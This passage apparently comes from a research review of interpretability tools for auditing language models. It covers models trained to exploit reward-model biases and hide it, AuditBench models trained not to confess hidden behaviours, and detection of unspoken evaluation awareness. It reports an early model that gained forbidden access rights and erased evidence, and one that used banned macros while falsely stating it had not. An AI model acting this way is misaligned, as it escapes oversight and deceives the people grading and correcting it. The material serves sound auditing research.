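Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder task with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits biases in reward models. Marks and colleagues (2025) designed this model organism, whose training began with documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disfavouring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

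The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the model, and depending on the run it also had an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for the training data. To succeed, the agent's report had to establish that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list strange habits.

Agents with an NLA could win without any access to the training data, which no earlier tool had reliably made possible. In a typical winning run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, which identified the habit as a known reward-model bias. NLAs also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. SAEs trained on generic text, which lacked a feature for reward-model bias in general, did not reliably help in either case. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained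 on text that included the Oxford documents.

When the agent could see only the data from the first stage of training, plain search was enough and the NLA added nothing. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with all of the data did worse. They assumed the misbehaviour came from later training and spent most of their searches on data from those stages. An auditor with good data access may therefore gain more from a better search strategy than from an NLA.

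Some of the researchers' choices favoured the NLA. They placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. However, the SAE read the same layer and did not help. The researchers also changed the grading rules so that evidence from the model's internals could count as proof, because they thought the old rules gave it too little weight. The NLA mainly helped agents see what the strange habits had in common, and did not significantly increase the number they found.

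### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A result from one model may depend on how that model was trained, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained each version to have its behaviour using either documents describing it or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

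An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 talked to each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| Added to ordinary conversation | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2 |
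| Forcing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6 |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The helper was another language model that wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the replies. Without it, the same techniques did no better than conversation, so the strength of a "black-box" baseline depends on how much effort goes into the prompts.

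Activation oracles and one kind of steering did best among the white-box tools, each beating plain conversation on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens added little on any type of model. On models trained with documents and given the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with example conversations, they made almost no difference. On models with the strongest training against confession, tools that helped elsewhere often made the investigator do worse.

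These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence and still not help, because the agent rarely used the tool, could not separate signal from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. The comparison was also uneven, because the helper wrote new prompts for the black-box techniques, whereas the oracle read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The oracle might have done better with its own helper.

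The benchmark appeared before NLAs, so it doesn't rank them. It also doesn't rank circuit analysis as a whole, because its agents had no attribution graphs. The agents in the reward-model audit didn't have them either, so the poor results for SAEs show only that a list of active features is not much use to an investigating agent.

### Predicting what a prompt edit will do

All of these tests used planted behaviours. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour that arose by itself in replies to real users' prompts. In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code containing this function:

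randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Gemma answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The input names "max" and "min" caused this mistake. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced it from 26 of 30 replies to one of 30.

Claude Opus 4.6 carried out this kind of investigation automatically, with about 10 to 15 edits for each behaviour. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and discarded those in between. Another model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It either read the transcript alone or could also call an interpretability tool up to five times. It could use the tool to read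 activations but not to change them, since changing them would come close to running the experiment.

These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking:

| Predicting model | Transcript only | With oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

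No tool improved on the transcript, and Gemini did considerably worse with the NLA. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B was the target. Varying the number of tool calls and token positions didn't change it, nor did having another model spend a night improving the prompts.

The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions repeated this phrase without mentioning the surrounding code, which suggested a memorised association, and Opus correctly changed its prediction. In another case, Gemma filled in a Twitch channel name the user had never given, "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and Opus, which had predicted correctly without the tool, changed to a wrong prediction.

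Across all claims, the NLA made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did change the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so overall accuracy fell by about two points. Opus seems to have treated the lack of a clue as evidence of no effect. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims. Weaker hints were common, but mostly repeated what Opus could already see in the transcript.

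Training on the results of such experiments worked better. After training on about 37,000 claims about itself, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits almost as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. But Llama-3.1-8B predicted them just as well after training on the same claims about Qwen, so there was no sign that a model has privileged access to its own behaviour. In contrast, models in the hint-removal study predicted the effect of removing a hint better for themselves than for each other. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but the more varied task may need more training data before any advantage appears.

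### Why the tools help in some tests and not others

Planted secrets usually leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. If a model is hiding the word "moon", for example, an explanation of its activations may mention the moon even when the prompt is about cooking. Investigators can therefore succeed by looking for ideas that don't appear in the text. In the prompt-edit study, however, the cause was already in the prompt. The predictor had to work out which of many visible details mattered, and the tools rarely identified them.

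This explanation also fits Opus 4.6 replying in Russian. Nobody had planted that behaviour, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the English prompt clearly pointed to it. The deciding factor may be whether the activations contain something absent from the text, and planting a behaviour is only the easiest way to produce this.

Supporters could answer that NLAs are for suggesting hypotheses, not for judging them. To test whether NLAs are needed for this, Karvonen and colleagues wrote short descriptions of four behaviours that NLAs had helped explain, leaving out the causes. They then asked older Claude models, whose training data predated the NLA paper, to guess the causes. For every behaviour, the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. One behaviour was replying in the wrong language because of faulty training data, which Opus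 4.1 guessed first in nine of ten attempts and Opus 4.5 in three of ten. These results weaken the claim that nobody would have thought of the causes without an NLA. However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and may have included the details that pointed to them, whereas an auditor with a long transcript first has to notice which details matter.

The study is weaker evidence about problems that editing the prompt can't settle. The researchers could confirm the cause of every behaviour they studied by changing the prompt, so an auditor with access to the model could do the same and would not need a tool. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but consider the failure a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced its behaviour.

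### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Developers have good reason to compare the two approaches, because a model's output can mislead them. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 detected evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5%. Yet spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who monitored only the output would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being evaluated.

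Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for cases where Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested but did not say so. They read descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted a transcript as aware if any description indicated that the model thought it was in a test. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.

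The percentages depend heavily on how they are counted. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one error among 50 descriptions would be about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If it wrongly flagged one in 100, the chance would be 39%. The researchers therefore use the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

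Besides comparing tests with real use, the researchers checked the measure by steering the model. They took the steering direction from the difference between a prompt that mentioned testing and one that didn't, and the NLA's rate moved as expected on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know what it was. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

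The result was reversed in one evaluation, the blackmail scenario, where suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's responses than in the NLA's descriptions. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and the suspicion took up only a small part of them, so a random sample of 50 tokens often missed it.

Šekrst and Geld's objection that the NLA may only be tracking artificial-sounding prompts applies to all three checks. The steering result is also weak because a direction taken from a prompt about testing may only add the concept of testing to the activations. The NLA could report that concept correctly even if the model had formed no belief about its own situation. Tests in which the prompt looks artificial but the model has good reason to think the situation is real, or the reverse, would do more than another comparison of tests with real use to show whether the NLA tracks the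 prompt's style or the model's belief about its situation.

### A model that marks its suspicions

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on roughly 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep using the sign but stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The sign served as a label for whether the model believed it was being evaluated in each response.

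They used this label to test ten linear probes, activation oracles and 22 measures from the Jacobian Lens. Like the logit lens, the Jacobian Lens translates an activation into likely words, but it also approximates the effect of the remaining layers. They built all of these tools on the original Qwen, which had not learned what the sign meant, and applied them to activations from before the sign appeared. None reliably predicted which responses would contain the sign. Donnelly and colleagues did not test NLAs, so this result does not contradict the findings on Opus 4.6, but it shows that a tool built for the purpose can fail even when the cues are obvious.

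The label also has problems. When told that it belonged to the invented family, the model used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of requests from HarmBench, a safety test. Adding a sentence saying that the conversation was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%. The model therefore seems to use the sign when questions look like exams. It may sometimes recognise a safety test without using the sign, and a tool that correctly detected this awareness would be scored as wrong.

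### Audits of models before release

Anthropic uses these methods to audit its own models before release. Its audit of Opus 4.6 combined NLAs with attribution graphs and steering, as with the rigged calculator that returned 492. Auditors used the mechanistic tools mainly to check an explanation or to see how the model behaved when steered away from suspecting that it was being tested.

Researchers have since used NLAs in several other audits. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how it would be graded, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. Bazzani and Mossing also describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain access rights it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

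In another Mythos Preview transcript, the instructions prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. Descriptions from the NLA presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone reading the script could see that the line was false, so what the NLA added was the motive, which is the hardest part to confirm.

Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic used interpretability tools on such questions, including questions about unspoken negative emotions, in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic hedges most of these examples, because nobody knows how far to trust the tools where no other method can check them. The tools may also support an idea researchers already have. For example, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that an answer was 24 and then kept writing 48. Researchers already suspected that it had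 memorised the problem with a wrong answer before they used an NLA to investigate.

### What each method costs

The published figures cover models of different sizes, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Method | Preparation | Each use |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 10 H100 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model; 90 hours on newer H200 chips for 70 billion | A short answer to each question |
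| NLA | 576 H100 hours for 27 billion parameters, plus the warm start | About 500 tokens for each activation |
| Attribution graph | An estimated 3,800 H100 hours to train a transcoder for 9 billion parameters | Manual labelling and grouping for each prompt |
| Automated prompt edits | None | $1–2 for each behaviour, plus the cost of running the target model |

The NLA figure comes from a run for Gemma 3 27B that took a day and a half on 16 chips. An NLA may not need retraining for each new version of a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the released NLAs still worked on lightly fine-tuned models, although reconstruction got noticeably worse for the largest model. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was no longer usable on a version of the model that had been retrained much more heavily on code.

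An NLA would have to write about 5 million tokens to describe every token of a 10,000-token transcript, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts. Probes and SAEs need far less computation per token, so they are better suited to monitoring a model continuously. Auditors can instead run the NLA on selected tokens, but Torrielli and colleagues warn that this could miss threats. Averaging neighbouring activations also reduces computation, and Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA to read averages over as many as 256 tokens. This suits information spread over a long passage, but it can obscure a signal that appears at only a few tokens. In their tests, the NLA revealed a secret word less often as the window widened.

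The main resource needed to use attribution graphs is people's time. Šekrst and Geld argue that the method takes too much work per prompt to scale to models that people use billions of times a day. Automated prompt edits could help auditors choose which transcripts to trace. They require no access to activations, and each edit tests the model itself.
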